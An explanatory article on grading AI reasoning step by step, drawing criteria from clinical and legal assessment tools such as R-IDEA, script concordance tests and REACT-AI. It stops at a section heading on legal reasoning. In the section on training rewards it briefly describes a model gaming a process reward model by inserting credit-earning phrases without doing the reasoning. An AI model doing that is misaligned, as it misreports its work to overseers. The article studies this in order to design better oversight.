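# Professional reasoning standards in law and medicine as criteria for step-by-step AI oversight

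## What is step-by-step supervision of an AI, and why look to the professions for its criteria?

Professional standards for doctors, lawyers and engineers cover how they reach a conclusion as well as whether it is right. In a negligence claim, the court applies the standard of care, which is the legal measure of whether a professional acted with reasonable skill. A doctor can meet that standard even when the patient dies. Clinical guidelines are published recommendations for what doctors should do under stated patient conditions. Law students in common-law countries learn to set out an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC), and an examiner can mark each part.

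AI researchers have recently come to need standards of the same sort. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, on the way to an answer. Outcome supervision means training or judging a model only by its final answer, while process supervision means training or judging it by the intermediate steps. Process supervision needs step criteria, which are tests that a grader can apply to one identifiable part of an answer without knowing whether the final answer was right. Such criteria are fairly easy to find in mathematics but not in medicine or law, where the professions' own norms are the obvious place to look.

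### A right diagnosis from a wrong rule

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tests AI systems with questions about real hospital records. One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer depends on the patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The benchmark counts a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, as acute kidney injury.

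Take an invented patient, and a model that writes four steps:

1. The patient's baseline creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL.
2. The day after the scan it is 1.6.
3. Any creatinine above 1.3 means acute kidney injury.
4. The patient therefore has acute kidney injury.

The diagnosis is right, but step 3 is false. The criteria require a change from the patient's own baseline and set no fixed ceiling. The rule in step 3 would misdiagnose someone with long-standing kidney disease whose creatinine has been 1.6 for years, and miss someone whose level jumped from 0.5 to 0.9. Outcome supervision gives this answer full marks, while process supervision marks step 3 wrong.

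AI systems commonly reach correct conclusions through faulty steps. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases and found 65.3% to 76.1% of verdicts correct. When they gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. For the worst-affected system, about one correct verdict in five rested on a prohibited shortcut. In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) studied small models that had learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning. Averaged over clinical, legal and industrial tasks, 19.1% of the models' correct conclusions came with at least one step that contradicted a known rule. Training that corrected the reasoning from the first wrong step onward could reduce that rate to 4.4%. All these figures concern the written steps, which may not reflect the computation that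 produced the answer.

### Scoring the steps and combining the scores

A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning. It takes the problem and the solution so far and gives each step a number, which researchers usually read as the probability that the step is correct. Most early ones were classifiers that gave only this number. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained one that writes out its check of each step before giving a verdict, so a reader can see why a step failed.

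Ranking whole answers requires one number per answer, so the step scores must be combined, and the choice of formula can change the ranking. Suppose a process reward model gives the four kidney steps 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.95, with the low score correctly marking the false rule. A second answer reaches the same diagnosis in eight smaller steps, all sound, and each scores 0.85.

| Answer | Product | Minimum | Mean |
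|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one false | 0.279 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Eight steps, all sound | 0.272 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The product ranks the flawed answer slightly higher, because every extra step lowers the score. The minimum uses only the worst step's score and separates the two answers clearly. The mean ranks them correctly, but three good steps nearly offset the bad one.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and noted that this slightly favors shorter solutions. The choice hardly mattered in their mathematics tests, where accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a small edge for the mean but adopts the minimum, on the ground that a single error invalidates a whole proof. That reason applies less well to medicine, where a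 doctor may have three independent grounds for a diagnosis and a mistake about one doesn't undermine the other two. A professional norm would therefore have to specify which errors invalidate the conclusion, as well as which steps are wrong.

### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model learns from labelled reasoning steps, and at first people supplied the labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had annotators mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, meaning the first step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human worked solutions. Their reasoning differed much more. When the first model's answer was correct,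 its reasoning still contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed with harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project stopped at the first negative one. A process reward model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions out of a pool than a reward model trained on final answers. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the other model. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions.

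Labelling by hand is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without it. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times (eight, in their main set-up), and counted how many of the continuations reached the known answer:

label of a step = continuations that reach the known answer ÷ continuations sampled

If six of eight continuations from a step reach the correct answer, the step's label is 0.75. A cruder version labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the cruder labels, then used its scores as training rewards. This raised a small open model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using rewards from a model trained on final answers.

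In the kidney case, if the answer is cut off after step 3, nearly every continuation will observe that 1.6 exceeds 1.3 and diagnose acute kidney injury, which is the known answer, so the false rule gets a high label. Such a label is a forecast of the final result. Accordingly, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that when labels come from continuations, the last step's score is a better rating of a whole solution than the product or the minimum of the step scores. The harm is limited in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expected the results of the two kinds of supervision to differ more in other fields.

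Both sources of labels also depend on knowing the correct answer. Lightman's labellers saw the correct final answer while they marked, Uesato's saw a full reference solution, and counting successful continuations requires knowing what success is. Many professional questions have no known correct answer when the reasoning is marked. It may take years to learn whether a course of cancer treatment was the better choice, and even then one patient's survival is weak evidence. Judges on the same court dissent from one another. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that open-ended tasks may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences.

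Detailed rules reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. To produce reference verdicts, Chatrath and colleagues had three leading models judge their 750 cases using the same full specifications. The models all agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different verdicts on 11. One of the four permitted verdicts is "medically ambiguous", for records that contain the relevant evidence but support no single defensible reading.

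Human labellers also face the problem of defining a bad step. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that conventions differ even within mathematics. Its own labels mark the first step that lacks justification, while a widely used benchmark counts missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to law and other subjects, instructs its labeller to mark a step bad if checking it would take extensive effort or obscure references. A labeller following that instruction would reject a sound legal argument based on a little-known precedent. In medicine, a step can be accurate and still be bad. *MedPRMBench* (2026) lists 14 types of reasoning error, including unnecessary examinations that do not change the clinical decision.

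### Three uses of a step criterion

People can use a step criterion as a training reward, a test before release, or a check on live work, and each use has different requirements.

A training reward has to score very large numbers of answers with no person reading them, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself trained to judge, so it can be gamed. The model being trained might learn to write "compared with the patient's baseline" in every answer because the phrase earns credit, whether or not it made the comparison.

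Testing before release allows slower and more expensive grading, and graders can consult a reference verdict. A flawed criterion distorts the published score but doesn't affect the model, at least until developers start training towards the test.

When a clinician or a monitoring system reviews live work, they check an answer about a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. They must be able to apply the criterion using the file alone, and quickly enough to catch a bad step before anyone acts on it. A norm that works well for ranking AI systems may be useless here if a specialist needs two hours to apply it.

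### Rubrics and LLM judges

Each of these uses requires written criteria. A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria for grading an answer. Rubrics come from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their spread through AI research. Some rubrics score broad qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, while others use yes-or-no items. Either kind can address the final response or the steps before it. Step criteria are closest to yes-or-no items about steps. Chatrath and colleagues' rubric, for example, has "must do" and "must not" items with different weights. For the kidney case, a "must do" item might be "compares the creatinine with the patient's own baseline". Chen and colleagues also describe rubrics already built from established professional standards, such as legal statutes and financial guidelines.

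An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often with a rubric in its instructions. It is cheap and needs no special training, but it can be erratic. Khalifa and colleagues used general-purpose reasoning models to check mathematical solutions step by step. Changing a few words of the instruction could move the result by 3 to 4 points on F1, a 100-point scale that balances missed errors against false alarms. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their output limit, without giving a verdict. Training on 1,000 worked examples of checking fixed much of this. Such training does not fix a badly written criterion, because even a reliable judge will apply the criterion as written.

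### Measuring whether graders agree

A criterion is of little use if two competent graders apply it differently, and a simple percentage of agreement can hide how much they differ. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 steps. Both pass 88, both fail 2, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of all the steps, but on only 2 of the 12 that at least one of them failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each grader passes 93 steps in 100 and fails 7. If they marked at random in those proportions, they would both pass a step 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 of the time and both fail it 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005 of the time, for a chance agreement of about 0.87. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

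kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but can also handle more than two graders, missing marks and graded scales. Both measures come out low when nearly all steps pass, as they do here, so the raw counts are useful alongside them.

Real step labels show the same pattern. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a process reward model for systems that search for documents and then answer questions. Researchers checked a sample of the automatic labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them. In a separate check against a leading model, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that check, but they are the steps that matter most for a diagnosis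 or a legal opinion. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that raters disagreed about reasoning in grade-school arithmetic. Their 19.8% rate of faulty reasoning is an average across raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must see the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

### Five tests for a professional norm

Professional norms developed in settings where outcomes are late, uncertain or disputed, and the mathematical methods work poorly in such settings. This makes the norms candidates for step criteria, but does not establish that they are suitable. The five tests used below to assess them are this reference's own, not an established standard.

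1. The norm picks out an identifiable part of the answer. "Compare the creatinine with the patient's own baseline" does so, and "exercise sound clinical judgement" does not.
2. A grader can judge it on what was known at the time. A norm that needs the outcome is outcome supervision under another name, and it cannot help with live work.
3. Competent graders agree on it after correction for chance.
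4. It allows different valid routes. Two guidelines can lead by different steps to one clinical answer, a situation that *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) calls path multiplicity, and a reward tied to one route penalises the other.
5. Meeting it goes with better decisions, or has value of its own. A valid line of reasoning does not by itself fix the correct answer, so the link to better decisions needs evidence. Some norms may deserve their place without that evidence: a judge's written reasons give the losing side something to appeal against, and they can make a ruling legitimate whether or not they make it more accurate.

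## How is a doctor's reasoning graded, and how do AI models score on the same tests?

Medical educators grade reasoning because a trainee who reaches the right diagnosis for a bad reason may get the next patient wrong. They cannot watch anyone think, so they grade a written note, a change of opinion when a new finding arrives, a decision at a critical point in a case, or behaviour in a simulated emergency. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that screened 377 studies and concluded that only a programme of several assessments can establish competence in clinical reasoning. Since 2024 researchers have given several of these tests to AI models, and one model scored higher than senior physicians on one test but lower on another.

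### Marking an admission note

When a patient enters hospital, a doctor writes an admission note that includes an assessment of what is wrong and why. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents a ten-point scale for grading that assessment, the Revised-IDEA or R-IDEA score. It is based on an older scale, IDEA, whose letters stand for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that might account for the patient's problem), explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternative diagnoses explained. To revise the older scale, four physicians read 90 notes in three rounds, discussed the marks on which they differed, and wrote a description for each level.

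Here is a short invented note, about a patient much like the one in the kidney example above:

> A 70-year-old woman with diabetes has acute kidney injury. Her creatinine has been rising for two days, since a CT scan with contrast dye. The contrast is the most likely cause because her creatinine went from 1.0 to 1.6 the day after the scan, and diabetes raises the risk. Dehydration is less likely because her blood pressure is normal.

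| Part | What earns points | Mark for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, main complaint, time course, and precise medical terms | 4: diabetes, rising creatinine, two days, "acute kidney injury" |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for a vague or implied list, 2 for an explicit list in an explicit order | 2: contrast first, dehydration second |
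| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 2: timing of the rise, diabetes |
| Alternative diagnosis explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 1: normal blood pressure |

The note earns 9, well above the 6 that marks high-quality documentation. One more finding against dehydration would make it 10.

Suppose the patient's chart shows a blood pressure of 85/50 on the night of the scan. The note's only evidence against dehydration is then wrong, and low blood pressure may well have caused the injury. A grader who reads only the note would still give it 9. Schaye and colleagues also graded without access to the full charts, so they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They intended supervising doctors, who know the patient, to assess both. The false rule from the earlier example,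 that any creatinine above 1.3 means acute kidney injury, could also go unpenalized because it links an objective finding to a diagnosis.

The evidence for R-IDEA mainly shows that graders use it consistently. Three of its developers independently scored 50 notes, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84, compared with 0.55 when the panel tried the older scale on 15 notes. Other faculty needed only a 15-minute introduction to R-IDEA. Its four parts are less closely related to one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a test's items rise and fall together, was 0.53 for the whole scale and 0.69 without the summary.

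Across 252 notes by 30 trainees, the average score was 5.75, and 53% of notes reached the cut-off. Trainees scored well on the summary (3.37 out of 4) and badly on explaining alternatives (0.49 out of 2). The developers did not compare the scores with any other measure of the trainees' ability, so the study doesn't show whether doctors who write better notes make better diagnoses.

The scale relies on features a grader can count, so it also suits automatic marking. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes models that mark the differential and the explanation in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training). The developers used 1,150 past notes from two medical schools, with clinicians' R-IDEA ratings as the reference. A model that learns from such ratings learns to recognise whether a note contains an explanation, but it would need the patient's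 chart to check whether the explanation is true.

### A near-perfect score for an AI model

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the largest comparison between AI models and physicians on R-IDEA. The first version, posted in 2024, was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The study includes five experiments on written cases and one on real emergency patients. Most of the experiments used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering.

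The R-IDEA evaluation used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has four stages, from the first presentation to the test results. At each stage the model wrote a summary of the problem, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a justification, giving 80 answers in total. Two senior physicians scored the answers, and a third resolved their disagreements.

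The model got a perfect 10 on 78 of the 80 answers. GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model) did so on 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) on 28 of 80, and residents on 16 of 72. The two graders gave the same score 79 times out of 80, for a kappa of 0.89.

These figures show that o1-preview sets out its reasoning more completely than doctors do, but they are weaker evidence that it reasons better. The prompt specified a summary, a ranked list and a justification, which all earn points, and a model can easily write out every reason. A doctor may omit the second argument against an unlikely diagnosis because any colleague would know it. The human and GPT-4 scores also came from an earlier study, so the comparison is fair only if both sets of graders were equally strict. Because o1-preview received 78 perfect scores out of 80, the scale cannot distinguish it from a better model.

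In the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues also looked at "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even when they are unlikely. In the first-stage answers to 18 cases, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. With only 18 cases, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, it found a very large gap in perfect scores but no demonstrable gap on the item that matters most for patient safety.

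Another experiment used a rubric that comes closer to checking content. Graders gave points for plausible initial diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. On six cases that had never been released to the public, o1-preview's median score was 97%. GPT-4 had scored 92%, compared with 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with ordinary reference sources. o1-preview's estimated lead over the physicians with ordinary sources was 20 percentage points, just short of statistical significance.

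The emergency experiment attracted the most attention, but it graded the diagnoses rather than the reasoning behind them. The team gave two attending physicians and the full version of o1 the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital, as they stood at three points in the visit. At triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. On admission to a ward or intensive care, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%.

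The graders in this experiment could seldom tell the model's answers from the doctors'. To make the answers hard to tell apart, the team had reduced each one to a list of at most five diagnoses, which removed the reasoning. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the paper but objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions". The doctors and the model had given second opinions on paper and managed no patients.

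### Changing an opinion by the right amount

The script concordance test examines a single step of reasoning, namely how far a new finding should change a doctor's opinion. In an example from *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), a 45-year-old man has had chest pain and shortness of breath for five hours. The candidate learns that the man's right leg is swollen, with dilated veins, and judges whether this makes a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) more or less likely. The five-point scale runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

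The test has no single answer key. A panel of experts answers the same question, and each answer earns credit in proportion to its popularity among them:

credit = experts who chose this answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

If 6 of 10 experts choose +1, 3 choose +2 and 1 chooses 0, a candidate earns 6/6 = 1 for +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for +2, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for 0 and nothing for either negative answer. Partial credit leaves some room for different defensible judgements, and the panel can score the question without anyone knowing what disease the man turned out to have. The test therefore judges one step in isolation, on the information available at the time, as a step criterion must.

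McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sets used in several countries, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared AI models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%. The journal version in *NEJM AI* (2025) covered ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

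o1-preview far outscored attending physicians on R-IDEA but scored below them on script concordance. It also scored below GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. One possible reason is that a model can state its reasons thoroughly, which earns credit on R-IDEA, but give them the wrong weight, which loses credit on script concordance.

McCoy and colleagues traced the low scores to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom recognised that a new finding should change nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to strong answers. Overconfidence would be a serious fault in a system that revises its diagnosis as results come in, but the models may partly just be in the habit of choosing the ends of the scale. The scale doesn't define "much more likely" as a number, so in the example above, a candidate who gets the direction right but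 prefers the ends of the scale loses half a mark, even if their probability estimate matches the experts'.

Questions that call for a number avoid this difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five short cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered. Each required the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had derived reference ranges from the medical literature. These are the median estimates for three of the questions:

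| Question | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive test | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

On the urinary infection question, o1-preview's estimate was off by about 80 percentage points. This supports McCoy's view that the model is overconfident, since it also erred when giving plain probabilities. But the clinicians' estimates were also far too high, and the model did much better than they did on the heart question. If the reference ranges are sound, the experience that raises a doctor's score on a script concordance test does not guarantee accurate probability estimates.

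### The dispute over expert panels

A panel's votes measure opinion, and critics of the test have questioned what a high score means. Lineberry and colleagues argued that experts' answers vary too much to serve as a standard. According to Wan and colleagues' account of the debate, panels on complex or controversial cases can disagree widely, and even their most popular answer can change over time. The scoring formula gives partial credit for minority answers. Suppose six experts think a finding supports a diagnosis and three think it counts against it. A candidate who agrees with the three earns half a mark, although the finding can't both support and count against the diagnosis in the same patient. The candidate earns that half mark whether the case is open to two readings or the three experts made a mistake.

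Clarence Kreiter raised a different objection: the test records a number, and there was no firm evidence that candidates reach it by interpreting the clinical data. To address the first objection, defenders of the test recommend using simple cases and removing questions on which the panel splits. Lubarsky and colleagues, also defending the test, responded to Kreiter's objection by suggesting that candidates explain their answers.

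Wan and colleagues had 209 Australian medical students write down their reasons before choosing an answer, on 38 questions that had passed a check for split expert panels. The students' reasoning agreed with the experts' in 1,673 of 1,679 answers with full credit and 696 of 700 with partial credit, and it was faulty in 312 of 315 with no credit. The partial-credit figures suggest that students who gave a minority answer usually had a respectable argument for it.

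This evidence has limits. One researcher coded all the explanations, and "correct" meant in agreement with the panel, so a student who shared the panel's mistake would count as correct. An earlier study of trainee paediatricians by Power and colleagues did find right answers with wrong reasoning, and sound reasoning behind answers that lost marks. Sound reasoning also lost marks on one of the Australian questions, about a man with three days of stomach pain that antacids relieved. The experts thought this history made an endoscopy much less appropriate. The school rewrote the question after some students assumed that the pain was a recurrence, reasoned correctly from that assumption and got no marks.

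The defence also narrows the test's use. If examiners remove every question that divides experts, the remaining questions provide little evidence about reasoning in cases where experts disagree. A hospital might particularly want to check an AI system's reasoning in those cases.

A panel of 15 or 20 specialists is expensive, and Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, tried replacing it with AI. GPT-4o wrote 32 questions on heart and lung disease. Three AI systems then answered them, once with the course materials and once without, to give the panel six votes. Twenty-five second-year students averaged 22.8 out of 32, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.76. Hudon and colleagues conclude that models with the course materials can reliably simulate expert reasoning. Their data don't show this, because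 they compared the models' answers with students' answers and not with those of a human expert panel. Internal consistency shows that the questions rank students similarly, but a consistently mistaken answer key can produce it too. If models do overuse the ends of the scale, as McCoy and colleagues found, a panel of models would make that habit the standard for grading students.

### Key features, and credit for long lists

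A key-feature problem tests only the few decisions in a case that determine the outcome or that doctors often get wrong, and leaves out routine steps that nearly everyone gets right. Georges Bordage, Gordon Page and colleagues developed the format for Canada's medical licensing examination. For the woman with the failing kidneys, the key features might be to stop a painkiller that harms the kidneys and to order an ultrasound scan for a blocked urinary tract. Success on one case is a poor predictor of success on another, so many short problems give a more reliable result than a few long ones. Candidates write their answers or choose them from a long menu. Examiners can cap the number of choices and give no marks to anyone who exceeds the cap.

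In the most quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five cases about treatment and next steps, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference sources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. A panel of physicians had written the rubric for an earlier study. The newsletter writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this rubric adds up points over 22 items and has no penalty for excessive or wrong tests. An answer that lists everything would therefore collect most of the points, while a focused answer could not.

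The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 answered the same cases under the same rubric and scored 42%, only slightly higher than the physicians. o1-preview must have written much longer lists than GPT-4, chosen better items, or both. Counting all the items in each answer, including the useless ones, would help show which.

In a separate experiment in the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues asked the model which tests to order in published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For a patient with suspected Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, it proposed about 30 tests or groups of tests and four specialist consultations. Graders gave 2 points for a plan nearly identical to the real one, 1 for a helpful plan and 0 for an unhelpful one, and they could not deduct points for excessive testing. In another case, the model proposed 20 investigations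 but still scored 0, because none of them was the blood ammonia test that led to the diagnosis.

Excess is a reasoning error in medicine, and MedPRMBench counts it as one. Every unnecessary test costs money, may frighten or injure the patient, and can produce a false alarm that leads to more tests. A training reward that only adds points would teach a model to order more tests. The key-feature format can counter this by limiting the number of choices the model may make, which requires no judgement about style.

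### Scales that describe behaviour

A behaviourally anchored rating scale has a written description of what the grader should see at each level, and the grader matches the performance to a description instead of relying on a general impression. The Rapid Evaluation Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Tool (REACT) is a scale of this kind for urgent care, with five domains of three levels each. Agha and colleagues report that seven clinician-educators used it to rate 41 simulated scenarios. Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, so the domains rose and fell together much more than the parts of R-IDEA do. Raters agreed only moderately on the marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, a measure that counts a disagreement by two levels as worse than a disagreement by one.

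In September 2026 Agha and colleagues published a plan for adapting the scale to AI models. Their version, REACT-AI, drops the communication domain, which graders can't observe in a written answer, and divides the remaining four into 13 items:

- Data gathering: understanding the problem, history, physical examination, investigations.
- Interpretation: summary of the problem, differential diagnosis, and justification, including the difference between the likeliest diagnosis and the one that a doctor must not miss.
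- Management: diagnostic strategy, treatment, and plans in case things go wrong.
- Reflection: recognising uncertainty, awareness of bias, and knowing what to learn next.

Each item is scored 1, 2 or 3. The score for a domain is the average of its items, and the total is the sum of the four averages, from 4 to 12. Suppose an answer gets 3, 3, 2 and 3 for data gathering (average 2.75), 3, 3 and 2 for interpretation (2.67), 2, 3 and 1 for management (2.00), and 1, 1 and 2 for reflection (1.33). The total is 8.75, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is (8.75 − 4) ÷ 8 × 100, or about 59. Because the four domains count equally, good data gathering can make up for a missing contingency plan. A hospital using the scale for live checks would probably also have to set a minimum for some items.

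Six commercial models will answer the cases with and without extended reasoning. For two of the providers, this means using a standard version and a separate reasoning version. In the first phase, trained clinicians and LLM judges will both score 180 answers to five cases. If the two groups agree well enough, the LLM judges alone will score 3,600 answers to 100 further cases.

Under a conflict-of-interest rule, no model judges an answer from its own family. The rule guards against self-preference, which earlier research cited by Agha and colleagues found could move scores by as much as 10 points on a medical chat benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, will score Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek V3 will score an item only if the first two judges differ by more than one point. In a separate track, each model will also score its own answers, and Agha and colleagues will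 measure its self-preference by subtracting the outside judges' average from the score it gave itself.

The rule removes an obvious bias, but the judges come from an older generation or a lower tier than the models they score, so they may overlook a subtle error that a stronger model would catch. Models from different families can also share a blind spot. The comparison with clinicians should reveal both problems, at least on the five shared cases. For each item, the judges must reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75, or the item goes back to human graders. The kappa threshold is demanding, since the human raters of the original REACT reached only 0.56.

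Five clinicians wrote seven cases and rejected two because they could not all agree on the ideal answer. This gives graders a firm standard but leaves out the kind of case on which good doctors differ. The choice of cases recalls the defence of script concordance. Agha and colleagues state that their scale measures the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer. At publication they had collected 173 students' answers but had not opened them, recruited the expert comparison group or generated any AI answers. They expect results in winter 2027.

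### Good final diagnoses and poor differentials

Newer AI systems can beat doctors at reaching the final diagnosis, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO did in the company's own study, published in *Science* in October 2026.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao and colleagues tested how 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, reason before reaching a final diagnosis. They used 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. HealthDay (2026) reported that the models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at generating lists of possible diagnoses (differentials). Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, adds that newer models built for reasoning did better than older ones but still had this weakness. Rao and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models cannot yet be deployed safely.

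Their overall score combines five domains: differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and a mixed group of other questions. HealthDay describes it as a normalised polygonal area. Imagine five spokes of equal length around a centre. The accuracy in each domain is a point on its spoke, and lines between neighbouring points enclose an area. If a, b, c, d and e are the five accuracies in order, then the area as a share of the largest possible one is:

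score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

The formula penalises a weak domain heavily. A model with 0.9 in four domains and 0.3 in the fifth averages 0.78 but scores 0.59. The formula also puts every model's score below its accuracy, so one that got 80% in all five domains would score 0.64. Mass General Brigham, the authors' institution, reports overall scores between 64% and 78%, which under this formula would correspond to about 80% to 88% accuracy in every domain. The order of the spokes also affects the score. Two domains at 0.3 and three at 0.9 give 0.45 if the weak domains are neighbours and 0.38 if they are not.

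The contrast between final and differential diagnosis is harder to interpret than the overall score because it depends on how the differential is marked. A final diagnosis is a single answer, but a differential requires several decisions, and a marker can give credit for each or require all of them to be right. Suppose a model must decide whether each of six conditions belongs on the list, and gets each decision right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would score 90% with credit for each decision, but only 0.9⁶, or 53%, if the whole list had to be right. Under the stricter rule, a model equally good at every judgement would appear much weaker at differentials than at final diagnoses. Rao's contrast is therefore evidence of a gap in reasoning only to the extent that it remains when differentials are marked with partial credit.

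Brodeur and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, giving a differential full marks if the true diagnosis was anywhere on it, whatever else it contained. Under this rule, o1-preview succeeded on 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although its first choice was right on only 52%. An examiner who required a complete list would fail a ranked list of five conditions that included the patient's actual disease but omitted one other condition on the examiner's key. The same list would get full marks from Brodeur's graders and both points for the differential on R-IDEA, which scores the order of the list but not its content.

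## How do law schools and courts judge legal reasoning apart from its result?

No later test can show whether a court read a statute correctly, the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Law teachers and reviewing courts therefore often have to assess an argument without an agreed right answer. Teachers prescribe a layout that lets them find and mark each part of the argument. Courts that review government decisions read the official's reasons and sometimes strike down a decision they might have upheld if the reasons had been better.

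### One dispute in two layouts

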